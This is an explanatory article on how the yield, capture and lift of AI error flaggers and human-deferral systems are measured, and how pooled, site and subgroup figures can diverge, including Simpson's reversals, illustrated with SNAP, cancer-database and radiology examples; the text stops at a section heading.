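# Pooled and subgroup performance figures for AI systems that flag errors or defer to humans

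## What do these systems do, and how is their yield measured?

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence to decide which cases need human attention. An error flagger scores finished decisions or outputs by how likely they are to be wrong and sends the highest-scoring ones to people for review. A deferral system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human. Developers often publish a system's results as a pooled figure, a single number computed on the cases of all sites or groups together. A manager deciding whether to install the system at one office needs the site figure, which is the same number computed on that office's cases alone. A subgroup figure is the same number computed for one group of people or cases. The pooled and site figures can differ widely, and understanding why requires knowing exactly what they count.

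### Two everyday examples

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State caseworkers decide whether a household qualifies and how much it should get, and they sometimes make mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a remedy called preauthorization review, in which an experienced colleague checks the caseworker's preliminary decision before any money goes out. An error flagger chooses the cases to review. It is a statistical model, trained on cases that auditors have already examined, that estimates the probability that each new case contains a payment error and puts the cases with the highest probability at the top of the reviewers' list. The model does not show where the error is, and a case at the top of the list may have none.

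*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek report by Blake, describes two tools of this general kind that states already use. Michigan's combines AI with fixed rules to spot inconsistencies before a case is final. Nevada's gives potential errors a risk score so that caseworkers can review the riskiest first.

People can't check everything, mostly because it would take too long. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers needed a little under five minutes per case to check only income. Chohlas-Wood's own simulation allows ten minutes for each of twelve parts of a case, so a full check would take two hours. A state with a large caseload doesn't have the staff for that, even though a 2025 federal law will make states with high payment error rates bear part of the cost of benefits. Experts also lack the time to check every record in a large scientific database. *No Value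 Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) proposes ranking ten thousand records mined from research papers by how suspicious they look, so that experts need to read only a few hundred.

One example of a deferral system is a help desk that runs on a language model. The model drafts an answer to every question, and a further step scores how likely each draft is to be right. High-scoring drafts go straight to the customer and the rest go to an employee, so a wrong answer with a high score reaches the customer unreviewed. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) work out the arithmetic of this arrangement and test it on mathematics problems. The share of cases that the AI decides itself is called its coverage. If employees can take 5 percent of the questions, coverage is 95 percent.

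### Three ways to spend a review budget

The review budget is the number or share of cases that people can review. An organisation with several sites has to decide how to divide it among them. Suppose an agency has two offices with 1,000 cases each and enough reviewers for 100 cases in total.

With a local budget, each office reviews a fixed share of its own cases, here the 50 most suspicious. Chohlas-Wood's simulation uses a local budget for each state. It scores cases in every state with the same models but ranks each state's cases separately.

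With a shared budget, both offices use one queue, which consists of the 100 highest scores across the two. One office might get 85 reviews and the other 15.

A fixed threshold applies the same score cut-off to every case, so the number of flags varies with the scores and the workload is unpredictable. The agency might get 60 flags one month and 140 the next. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed threshold in a tool that checks the boxes people draw around objects in flowcharts and phone screenshots. By default, the tool sends a box back for a second look when the estimated probability of a defect reaches 0.5.

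Reviewers can see different cases under each of these rules even when the scores are the same, so a published result is hard to interpret unless the publisher also states the rule.

### Yield, capture and lift

Four counts are enough for most of what follows. A site has N cases, of which W are wrong before any review. People review B cases, and E of those prove to be errors. Then:

- base error rate = W / N
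- budget share = B / N
- yield = E / B, the share of reviewed cases that prove to be errors (also known as precision)
- capture = E / W, the share of all errors that fall among the reviewed cases (also known as recall)
- lift = yield / base error rate

Reviewers who picked cases at random would, on average, find errors at the base error rate. A lift of 1 therefore means that the ranking adds nothing, and a lift of 3 means that each review is three times as likely to turn up an error as a random one. There is a second route to the same number:

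lift = (E / B) / (W / N) = (E × N) / (B × W) = (E / W) / (B / N) = capture / budget share

A flagger that catches 30 percent of errors by sending 10 percent of cases to review has a lift of 3, whatever the base error rate.

The official SNAP payment error rate is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits, so one large mistake can weigh more than several small ones. It is not a base error rate in the sense used here, because every measure above counts cases.

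The dollar value per read in Michigan's published results depends heavily on the denominator. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that a state official told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had done 17,500 AI-assisted case reads in three months, and that in about 1,500 of them the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. That is roughly $100 per read, but Blake divides the same $150,000 by all 17,500 reads, which gives less than $9 each. Neither figure is a yield, because neither counts how many cases were wrong. Blake notes that officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly, so nobody outside the agency can work out the tool's yield, capture or lift from the published results.

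A yield can also mislead when the count behind it is correct. A tool that keeps only its most confident flags will usually show a higher yield, but its report will omit the real errors among the flags it discarded. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a paper on AI code review, makes this point and credits older work by Chow and by El-Yaniv and Wiener for the underlying idea that an error rate can be interpreted only alongside the coverage at which it was measured.

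### A worked example from a cancer database

CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is a public database in which contributors record published findings on genetic variants in tumours. A small team of expert editors has to verify the entries, and *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as the bottleneck.

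The error flagger takes the paper behind an entry and picks out the five passages most relevant to that entry. A language model then labels those passages three times as supporting the entry, refuting it, or not containing enough information. The system flags the entry if any of the three labels differs from the one the entry implies. This rule is in effect a fixed threshold, since nobody sets the number of flags in advance.

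To find out how well the flags worked, experts checked 90 randomly selected entries, including entries without a flag:

| | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 73 | 76 |
| All | 7 | 83 | 90 |

The base error rate is 7/90, or 7.8 percent, and the budget share is 14/90, or 15.6 percent. Yield is 4/14, or 28.6 percent, and capture is 4/7, or 57.1 percent. (Reisle and colleagues give 57.2, apparently because they rounded before multiplying.) Lift is about 3.7, whether calculated as yield over base error rate (28.6 / 7.8) or as capture over budget share (57.1 / 15.6). An editor who reads flagged entries therefore finds errors nearly four times as often as one who reads entries at random. But these figures are based on seven errors, and one more among the unflagged entries would have lowered capture to 50 percent.

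Among the entries without a flag, 3 of 76 were wrong, or 3.9 percent. Gulati and Wunder give a formula for this remainder:

error rate among unreviewed cases = base error rate × (1 − capture) / (1 − budget share)

With the CIViC numbers, the formula gives 0.078 × 0.429 / 0.844, which is again 3.9 percent. For a deferral system, the result is the error rate on the cases the AI decides alone. Once the base error rate and the budget are known, capture and the remaining error rate can each be calculated from the other, so a vendor who reports both is not providing two separate pieces of evidence.

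Reisle and colleagues also ran the system on all 1,431 entries for which they had the full text of the source paper. It flagged 278. An expert could assess 245 of these and judged that 91, or 37.1 percent, needed action, including 25 that CIViC had already rejected. This yield has a much larger base than 14 flags, but capture and lift can't be calculated because nobody reviewed the other 1,153 entries. Similarly, an office that reviews only the cases its tool flags can calculate its yield but can't tell how many errors it is missing. To estimate that number, it also has to review a random sample of unflagged cases.

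### AUROC, and what it averages away

Yield, capture and lift all belong to one particular budget. Researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't need one, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one error and one correct case at random. AUROC is the probability that the error has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(error scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

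A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that connects this to capture. Imagine measuring capture at every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, and taking the average. Then:

average capture = ½ × base error rate + (1 − base error rate) × AUROC

The average gives a review budget of 80 percent of cases as much weight as a budget of 5 percent, but few organisations that need an error flagger could review 80 percent of their cases.

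Gulati and Wunder's experiment shows how similar AUROCs can hide a difference in the share of errors caught on a small review budget. Small open language models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers, and each answer was scored in two ways. The judge score is the probability that the model gives to "yes" over "no" in its verdict on the answer. The probe score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it judges. For the model Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the judge score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a gap too small to tell from chance. By the identity, average capture is about 84 percent for the judge score and 83 percent for the probe. But with a budget of 5 percent, the probe captured 40.2 percent of the wrong answers and the judge score only 30.8 percent. A buyer who could review one answer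 in twenty and chose by AUROC would have taken the judge score and caught almost a quarter fewer errors than with the probe.

### Ceilings

For a perfect AUROC of 1, that identity gives an average capture of 1 minus half the base error rate. This is less than 1 because even a perfect ranking leaves some errors unreviewed when there are more errors than reviews.

The reason is simple counting. Reviewers cannot find more errors than the cases they review, and they cannot find more errors than exist. In symbols, E is at most B and at most W. It follows that:

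- capture ≤ budget share / base error rate
- yield ≤ base error rate / budget share

(Both are also at most 1, of course.) Lift cannot exceed 1 / base error rate, nor 1 / budget share.

The review budget limits capture, as a September 2026 benchmark shows. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, exactly half of them made wrong on purpose. With a budget of 20 percent, reviewers see 144 answers, so capture can be at most 144/360, or 40 percent, however the answers are ranked. The paper reports the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which is 1 minus capture, as the wrong-answer exposure ratio. Random review leaves 80 percent exposed. The paper's ranking by estimated risk left 60.5 percent, which means that about 142 of the 144 reviews landed on a wrong answer. Saying that this ranking "misses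 60 percent of errors" would be true but very misleading, because with this budget any ranking would miss at least that many.

A benchmark in which half the answers are wrong is an extreme case, and Park and colleagues also tried lower base error rates with the same 20 percent review budget. The risk ranking left 15.5 percent of the errors unreviewed when 5 percent of answers were wrong, and 40.1 percent when 30 percent were wrong. Most of the 40.1 percent was unavoidable, since 20 reviews for every 30 errors leave at least a third of the errors unreviewed.

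When a system flags more items than there are errors, its yield can't reach 100 percent, even if it catches every error. The CIViC sample had 14 flags and 7 errors, so the highest possible yield was 50 percent. The actual yield was 28.6 percent, a little over half of that maximum.

Gulati and Wunder tested six combinations of model and problem set, all with a budget of 5 percent. Base error rates range from 6 to 49 percent (MATH is harder than GSM8K). The table gives their capture figures for the probe, while yield, lift and the ceilings are calculated from the formulas above.

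| Model and problem set | Base error rate | Yield | Capture | Highest possible capture | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 59% | 49% | 82% | 9.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 65% | 40% | 62% | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 81% | 23% | 28% | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 93% | 25% | 27% | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 92% | 17% | 19% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
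| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | about 100% | 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The probe looks best in the top row if judged by capture or lift, but best in the bottom row if judged by yield. In the bottom row it captured only a tenth of the errors, and no ranking could have captured more, because practically every review already found a wrong answer. In the top row it captured nearly half, and a better ranking could have captured a good deal more. Most of the variation in all three columns comes from the base error rate, so a "lift of 2" or "capture of 10 percent" is close to uninterpretable without the base error rate and the budget share.

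A ceiling on lift may also explain a result from the annotation tool of Zhang and colleagues. On flowcharts, the tool's lift was 2.89 whether reviewers looked at the top 1, 5 or 10 percent of boxes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors being spread fairly evenly. But lift would also be 2.89 at all three budgets if every highly ranked box were defective and about 35 percent of all boxes were (1 / 0.35 is roughly 2.9). In that case, the figure would reflect the test set's defect rate more than the tool's ability to find errors.

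### Finding an error and repairing it

Capture counts an error in full once it reaches a reviewer. Park and colleagues think this is too generous, and the second half of their benchmark tests that view. They compared two queues that use the same risk score. One ranks answers by risk alone. The other multiplies risk by estimates of how readily a reviewer could correct that type of error and how much harm it does. At 144 reviews, both queues were so close to the maximum capture that they had to be almost level. But of the roughly 160 errors in the benchmark that the available evidence was enough to correct, the risk-only queue caught about 43 and the other about 102.

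A wrong number in an answer about a financial table is easy to correct because the right number is in the table, but an answer that overstates a scientific finding may have no single correct replacement. The queue with the higher yield sent 93 percent of the wrong numbers to review and none of the overstated findings. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, this queue left 67 percent of the harm unreviewed, compared with 55 percent for the risk queue, because several of the more serious kinds of error were also hard to fix.

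The size of the gap is uncertain because the wrong answers are synthetic, the benchmark's own rules determine what counts as repairable, and the ranking uses error types closely related to those rules. When Park and colleagues assumed errors were 0.2 more correctable (on a scale from 0 to 1), the advantage vanished. Whatever the exact numbers, two queues can have the same yield and capture but leave very different amounts of work undone.

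The SNAP simulation also assumes a gap between finding errors and correcting them. Chohlas-Wood supposes that an ordinary check of one part of a case fixes the errors in it only half the time, and that a reviewer who follows up a correct AI flag fixes the error 80 percent of the time. At the 80 percent rate, a yield of 30 errors per 100 reviews produces 24 corrections. Income that an applicant never disclosed may leave no trace in the file. Even a confirmed error may have no ready correction, so *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* allows a curator to hold back a doubtful record, or give it less weight, when no verified repair is available.

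## How is a pooled yield built from the figures of each site?

A pooled yield is the average of the site yields, weighted by the number of flagged cases each site reviews. Suppose a company runs an error flagger at five offices. The largest office reviews 900 flagged cases and finds 360 errors, a yield of 40 percent. The four small offices review 25 flagged cases each and find 3 errors each, a yield of 12 percent. Altogether the company reviews 1,000 cases and finds 372 errors, so its pooled yield is 37.2 percent, about three times the yield at each small office.

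### The weights

Let N, W, B and E stand for the totals of cases, errors, reviews and errors found, as before, and let a small i mark the same counts at site i. The errors found at a site equal its reviews times its yield, so Eᵢ = Bᵢ × yieldᵢ. Adding these up over all sites and dividing by B gives the pooled yield. Pooled capture and the pooled base error rate follow in the same way, from Eᵢ = Wᵢ × captureᵢ and Wᵢ = Nᵢ × base error rateᵢ:

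- pooled yield = sum over sites of (Bᵢ / B) × yieldᵢ
- pooled capture = sum over sites of (Wᵢ / W) × captureᵢ
- pooled base error rate = sum over sites of (Nᵢ / N) × base error rateᵢ

If a measure divides one sum of counts by another, its pooled value is the average of the group values, weighted by each group's denominator (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). The paper's groups are the categories that a classifier assigns, but the arithmetic is the same for sites.

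A site can therefore have a large weight in one pooled figure and a small weight in another. For example, if an office has half of all cases but a tenth of all errors, its base error rate gets half the weight in the pooled base error rate, while its capture gets only a tenth of the weight in pooled capture.

Pooled capture weights each site by its number of errors, which exist before any software runs, so two flaggers tested on the same cases have the same weights. The weights in pooled yield are the numbers of reviews at each site. The organisation fixes those numbers if it uses local budgets, but with a shared budget or a fixed threshold they depend on the flagger's own scores. Two flaggers can then have different weights, so one can have the higher yield at every site but the lower pooled yield.

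### Pooling the cases or averaging the sites

The company could also take the simple average of its five site yields, which is (40 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 12) / 5, or 17.6 percent. This is less than half of the pooled 37.2 percent. Machine-learning researchers call the pooled figure a micro-average and the simple average a macro-average.

The pooled yield is the chance that a review picked at random from the whole company found an error. A head office that pays for the reviewers' time probably wants this number. The equal average is the chance of finding an error if one first picks an office at random and then a review at that office, so it better suits someone asking how the tool does at a typical office. Neither number helps the manager of a small office where the yield is 12 percent.

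Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or hospitals to a treatment rather than single patients. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish the average effect per participant from the average effect per cluster. The two can differ when outcomes or the treatment effect depend on cluster size, so an analysis designed for one may give a biased estimate of the other. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* re-analyses a published trial and finds odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83, depending on which effect is estimated. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment, and 1 means no difference.) Only the higher figure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Not all of the spread comes from the weighting, because the effects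 also differed in whether they described the whole trial population or a comparison within clusters.

For yields, the gap between the two averages has an exact size:

pooled yield − equal average = covariance of reviews and yield across sites / average number of reviews per site

The two averages agree only if sites with more reviews do not tend to have higher or lower yields. In a small example by Prati and Johari, a classifier assigns one category three times and two others once each, with precisions of 2/3, 1 and 0. The pooled precision is 3/5 and the equal average is 5/9. Two of the three precisions in the equal average rest on a single prediction each. The main practical weakness of averaging sites equally is that a site with one flag counts as much as a site with a thousand.

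A pooled figure and an equally weighted average can agree on one measure but differ on another. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with 100 observations in three classes. Precision is 80.0 percent when pooled and 80.1 percent when the classes are averaged equally. But recall is 80.0 percent when pooled and only 74.4 percent when averaged, because the classifier recognises only half of one minority class. A buyer who saw only the precision figures would not know about this weakness.

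A site with no flags has no defined yield, because the calculation would divide zero errors by zero reviews. In *aggmetrics*, Prati (2026) describes a software package that makes the analyst choose whether to leave such a group out, count it as 0, count it as 1, or report the result as undefined. When there are only a few sites, this choice can change the average a lot.

Equal averaging doesn't remove the influence of base error rates either. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that equally averaged precision still shifts when class frequencies change. Likewise, if caseworkers at one office start making more mistakes, the yield there will tend to rise, and so will the equal average, even if the flagger has not improved.

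Published figures sometimes mix the two conventions. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for research papers, pools recall over all papers but averages precision over the papers' surveys, giving each survey equal weight. It then combines the two in a single score. The best agent's recall is 20.92 percent when pooled and 22.14 percent when each survey has equal weight. The choice does little harm here because the agents rank in the same order either way and the developers state which convention they used.

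### How pooled lift can exceed the lift at every site

Lift doesn't follow the weighting rule. In counts, it is (E × N) / (B × W), a ratio of products rather than sums. Its pooled value can lie outside the range of the site values.

Suppose an agency has two offices with 1,000 cases each. The northern office gets 20 percent of its cases wrong (200 errors) and the southern office 2 percent (20 errors), so the pooled base error rate is 220/2,000, or 11 percent. The agency can review 200 cases. Its flagger is nearly useless because the score shows only which office a case comes from. A model could learn this from anything that marks the office, such as a form that only one of them uses.

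With a shared budget, every northern case outranks every southern case, so all 200 reviews go to randomly chosen northern cases. With local budgets, each office reviews 100 of its own cases, also chosen at random.

| | Shared budget | Local budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, north and south | 200 and 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Errors found, on average | 40 | 22 |
| Pooled yield | 20% | 11% |
| Pooled base error rate | 11% | 11% |
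| Pooled lift | 1.82 | 1 |
| Lift at the northern office | 1 | 1 |
| Lift at the southern office | none (no reviews) | 1 |

The tool's pooled lift of 1.82 came entirely from telling the offices apart. Within any one office, a manager who used it would do no better than by picking cases at random, even though the pooled figure implies that the tool nearly doubles the value of a review.

The 18 extra errors are still real. If the agency only wants to find as many errors as possible, sending every reviewer north is sensible and the pooled lift measures the benefit correctly. But anyone who knows last year's error rates could send them there without software, and all 20 southern errors would go unreviewed.

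It's possible to separate the two sources of lift. Work out how many errors the reviewers would find if each site did the same number of reviews as now but picked its cases at random. Then:

- allocation factor = the yield of those random reviews / pooled base error rate
- within-site lift = errors actually found / errors those random reviews would find
- pooled lift = allocation factor × within-site lift

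In the shared queue, 200 random reviews in the northern office would have a yield of 20 percent, so the allocation factor is 20/11, or 1.82, and the within-site lift is 1. Within-site lift is an average of the site lifts, weighted by Bᵢ × base error rateᵢ, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The allocation factor can move the pooled lift outside that range in either direction.

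This happens with good flaggers too. Suppose a better tool has a lift of 3 at both offices, so that its yield is 60 percent in the north and 6 percent in the south, and suppose for simplicity that these yields stay the same however many cases each office reviews:

| Reviews, north and south | Errors found | Pooled yield | Allocation factor | Pooled lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 50 | 93 | 46.5% | 1.41 | 4.2 |
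| 100 and 100 | 66 | 33% | 1 | 3 |
| 50 and 150 | 39 | 19.5% | 0.59 | 1.8 |

The tool is equally good at each office in all three rows, but its pooled lift ranges from 1.8 to 4.2. The result in the bottom row could occur with a fixed threshold if the scores were too high in the south, perhaps because the southern files are unusual inputs for the model.

When every site reviews the same share of its cases, the allocation factor is 1 and pooled lift is the average of the site lifts, weighted by each site's number of errors. In a simulation with local budgets, like Chohlas-Wood's, telling states apart therefore does not raise the pooled lift, as long as every state reviews the same share. It can still raise a pooled AUROC, because AUROC also compares errors at one site with correct cases at another.

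Other measures also break the weighting rule. Prati notes that the pooled value of balanced accuracy (the mean of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly) can lie outside the range of the class values, so no choice of weights can reproduce it. His package warns the user when this happens. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an example in which women and the rest of the population have similar odds ratios, but the odds ratio for the whole population is almost twice as large as in either group. The example uses the proportions of a randomised trial, so uneven assignment of treatment can't explain the result.

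### How a sample sets the weights

So far the weights have come from the reviews each site carried out. In a study, they can also come from the researchers' choice of which flags to check.

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, ran two language models over 55,339 X-ray reports from heart failure patients at a New York hospital. The system flagged the 606 reports in which both models independently found the same type of error. Two radiologists then checked 200 of these, 50 drawn at random from each of four error types. Negation errors assert a finding in one part of the report and deny it in another. Left/right errors name the wrong side of the body. Interval change errors alter a key detail, such as a measurement or whether a condition has worsened since the last scan. Transcription errors are misspelt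 or misheard words.

| Error type | Flags checked | Both radiologists confirmed | At least one confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 50 | 12 (24%) | 31 (62%) |
| Interval change | 50 | 15 (30%) | 46 (92%) |
| Left/right | 50 | 30 (60%) | 38 (76%) |
| Transcription | 50 | 42 (84%) | 48 (96%) |
| All | 200 | 99 (49.5%) | 163 (81.5%) |

The overall 49.5 percent weights each type by one quarter because the researchers checked equal numbers of each. The yield over all 606 flags weights each type by its actual share of the flags, which Sun and colleagues don't report. The two figures would agree if the types were equally common among the flags, or if the differences cancelled out.

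At least 50 of the 606 flags must have been of each of the four types, which leaves 406 of unknown type. Assuming each flag has one type and the yields in the sample hold for the rest, the yield over all 606 flags would be about 32 percent if all 406 were negation errors and about 73 percent if all were transcription errors. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the published confidence interval of 42.4 to 56.6 percent, which accounts for sampling error but not for the mix of types. The models had already assigned a type to every flag, so the pooled yield could be corrected by counting the flags of each type and reweighting the four yields, with no further work for the radiologists.

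The definition of a confirmed error matters about as much as the mix. The radiologists disagreed on 31 of the 50 interval change flags, so the yield for that type is 30 percent (second worst) if both have to confirm an error and 92 percent (second best) if one is enough.

Checking equal numbers of each type is a reasonable way to compare types, because it keeps a rare type from getting only three or four checks. The total is misleading only if readers treat it as the yield of the whole system.

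Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, avoided the problem, but with far more work. Two senior radiologists labelled all 95,582 eligible reports that a hospital in Kunming, China, produced over three months, and found errors in 4.6 percent of them. The language model Qwen3 flagged reports with a yield of 90 percent. The weights are the hospital's own, so this is the yield its reviewers would have seen in those months.

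The pooled yield of 90 percent is still an average over different types of error and scan. Qwen3's flags were correct 83 percent of the time for omissions, 75 percent for contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, and 100 percent for formatting mistakes and wrong units. These percentages count individual errors rather than whole reports, so they don't average exactly to 90. A hospital where more of the flags concerned contradictions could expect a lower yield, even if Qwen3 handled each type just as well there. CT scans made up 70 percent of the reports, so the pooled yield mostly reflects performance on CT.

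To compare Qwen3 with radiologists, Wang and colleagues used a separate set of 300 reports, 100 each from X-ray, CT and MRI, all of which contained errors. The set can be used to measure capture, and Qwen3 put 320 of the 335 errors in the right category. But the set can't provide a yield, because even a tool that flagged every report would score 100 percent.

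## Can a detector be better at every site and worse in the pooled figure?

Yes. Here are the results of two error flaggers, detector X and detector Y, which each flagged 200 cases from the same two sites:

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 12 errors in 20 flags (60%) | 90 errors in 180 flags (50%) |
| Site B | 36 errors in 180 flags (20%) | 2 errors in 20 flags (10%) |
| Both sites | 48 errors in 200 flags (24%) | 92 errors in 200 flags (46%) |

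X's yield is ten percentage points higher than Y's at each site, yet Y's pooled yield is almost twice as high. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which an ordering that holds within every subgroup flips in the pooled data. It happens here because flags at site A are much more likely to be right, and Y put 90 percent of its flags there while X put 90 percent of its flags at site B. X's pooled yield is therefore 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 percent, and Y's is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 percent.

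*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) names two effects closely related to Simpson's paradox, and both appeared in the pooled lifts for the northern and southern offices. The flagger that could only tell the two offices apart showed Yule's association paradox, in which two things are unrelated in every subgroup but related in the pooled data. The flagger with a lift of 3 at both offices and a pooled lift of 4.2 showed the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association is stronger or weaker than in any subgroup. A Simpson's reversal matters more to a buyer than either of these because it changes which product looks better.

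### When a reversal is impossible

If both detectors place the same number of flags at each site, yield can't reverse. Write wᵢ for the share of flags at site i, which is then the same for both. The two pooled yields differ by:

pooled yield of X − pooled yield of Y = sum over sites of wᵢ × (yield of X at site i − yield of Y at site i)

If X is better at every site, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is also positive, and X is better in the pooled figure too.

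The proof requires each site to account for the same share of X's flags as of Y's, so it still works if X makes twice as many flags as Y at every site. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this condition row uniformity and notes that randomised trials usually come close to it, because they tend to split patients evenly between treatments.

Randomising cases at each site doesn't by itself prevent a reversal, though. A company might pilot both detectors at several offices and assign cases to them at random, with each detector flagging a tenth of the cases it gets. If one office splits its cases 50:50 and another 90:10, the two detectors draw different shares of their cases from each office, and pooling can reverse the ranking of their yields. *Simpson's paradox visualized*, which examines a meta-analysis of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, gives the same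 warning about pooling patients from separate randomised trials.

A buyer who knows the site yields but not the flag counts can still check whether a reversal is possible. A pooled yield always lies between the lowest and highest site yields, so if X's worst site yield is higher than Y's best, Y can't have the higher pooled yield, whatever the flag counts. In the example, X's worst yield is 20 percent and Y's best is 50 percent, so the ranges overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some set of subgroup sizes will always produce a reversal when the ranges overlap.

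If both detectors run on the same cases, the one with higher capture at every site also has higher pooled capture. Pooled capture weights each site by the number of errors present there, and those numbers are the same for both detectors.

X and Y each made 200 flags and Y found more errors, so Y has both the higher pooled yield and the higher pooled capture. Y must therefore have the higher capture at one site or more, and it does at site A, where it found 90 errors and X found 12. At site B, X found more errors, 36 against 2. X is therefore better at both sites in yield but not in capture. X's 60 percent yield at site A also comes from a list of only 20 cases, and short lists usually have higher yields.

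Using lift instead of yield doesn't prevent the reversal. Two detectors that run on the same cases have the same base error rates, so their lifts reverse whenever their yields do. A similar reversal can occur when two deferral systems are compared by their accuracy on the cases they decide themselves. Each system's pooled accuracy weights the sites by the number of cases it keeps there, and the two systems may keep different numbers.

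### Which detector should the agency choose?

If reviewers can take cases from either site, Y is the better choice, because 200 reviews find 92 errors with Y and 48 with X. Y sends most of those reviews to site A, and that should count in its favor, as it does in the pooled yield.

The agency might find even more errors by keeping Y's allocation and using X to pick the cases. If X's yields held, 180 reviews at site A and 20 at site B would find 108 + 4 = 112 errors. But X's 60 percent yield at site A comes from only 20 cases and may not hold over 180.

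If each site has its own reviewers, nobody can carry out Y's allocation, so it doesn't help. If each site can do 100 reviews, then with the yields in the table X would find 80 errors (60 + 20) and Y would find 60 (50 + 10).

That calculation is only a rough guess. At site A, X would have to extend its list from 20 cases to 100, probably by adding less suspicious ones, while Y would keep only the best 100 of its 180. At site B the roles would be reversed. Given only the counts in the table, Y's best 100 flags at site A could contain as few as 10 errors or as many as 90. The agency has to rerun the comparison with equal budgets at each site, checking each detector's top 100 cases there. If one detector then has the higher yield at both sites, it will also have the higher pooled yield.

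The new comparison should also be larger, because X's lead at either site is much easier to put down to luck than the pooled gap of 44 errors. X's lead at site A would disappear if its 20 flags there had caught two fewer errors, and its lead at site B would disappear if Y's 20 flags there had caught two more.

### The same reversal between two sites

A reversal can also occur with a single flagger, when someone compares sites that handle different types of case. Two hospitals, P and Q, use the same tool to check reports on X-ray films and CT scans:

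| | Site P | Site Q |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 12 errors in 100 flags (12%) | 135 errors in 900 flags (15%) |
| Scans | 360 errors in 900 flags (40%) | 45 errors in 100 flags (45%) |
| All | 372 errors in 1,000 flags (37.2%) | 180 errors in 1,000 flags (18%) |

Q has the higher yield on films and on scans, but its pooled yield is less than half of P's. Scan flags are right far more often than film flags at both hospitals, and most of P's flags are on scans.

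Applying the same case mix to both hospitals removes the effect of the mix. With P's mix, Q's yields would give 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 45 = 42 percent, against P's actual 37.2. With Q's mix, P's yields would give 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 14.8 percent, against Q's actual 18. So Q leads by 3 to 5 points when the mix is the same, and P's pooled lead of 19 points comes entirely from its larger share of scans.

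Standardisation compares two methods on the same mix of cases. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, illustrate it with a well-known medical study of kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on small stones (93 percent against 87) and on large ones (73 against 69). Its overall success rate was lower, 78 percent against 83, because doctors used it on most of the large stones. With the same mix of stones for both treatments, the success rate is about 83 percent for open surgery and 78 percent for the less invasive procedure.

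The same thing happened between countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China and Italy, using reports from February and March 2020. Italy's rate was lower in every age group but higher overall. Most of the confirmed cases in China were people aged 30 to 59, while most in Italy were people aged 60 or older.

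The paper uses the two sets of figures to answer different questions. The total rates show how fatality would change on moving from China to Italy, with everything that differs between them, provided no hidden factor affects both country and outcome. Italy's age-group rates, applied to China's age mix, show whether Italy's approach would have been better for China's patients.

To plan next month's work, the managers at P and Q should use their overall figures, about 37 errors per 100 reviews at P and about 18 at Q, because these reflect the mix of cases each site will get. To find out where the tool works better on similar cases, they should compare the separate figures for films and scans.

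Even those figures don't show that the tool itself works better at Q, because a larger share of the reports there may contain errors. Adjusting for more features of the cases also has limits. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) tested when such an adjustment fully accounts for the gap between a model's average prediction error in a subgroup and in the whole population. The adjustment generally did so only if the groups differed in their mix of cases but not in how outcomes depended on the features, or if the features revealed group membership.

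### Why the table can't settle the question

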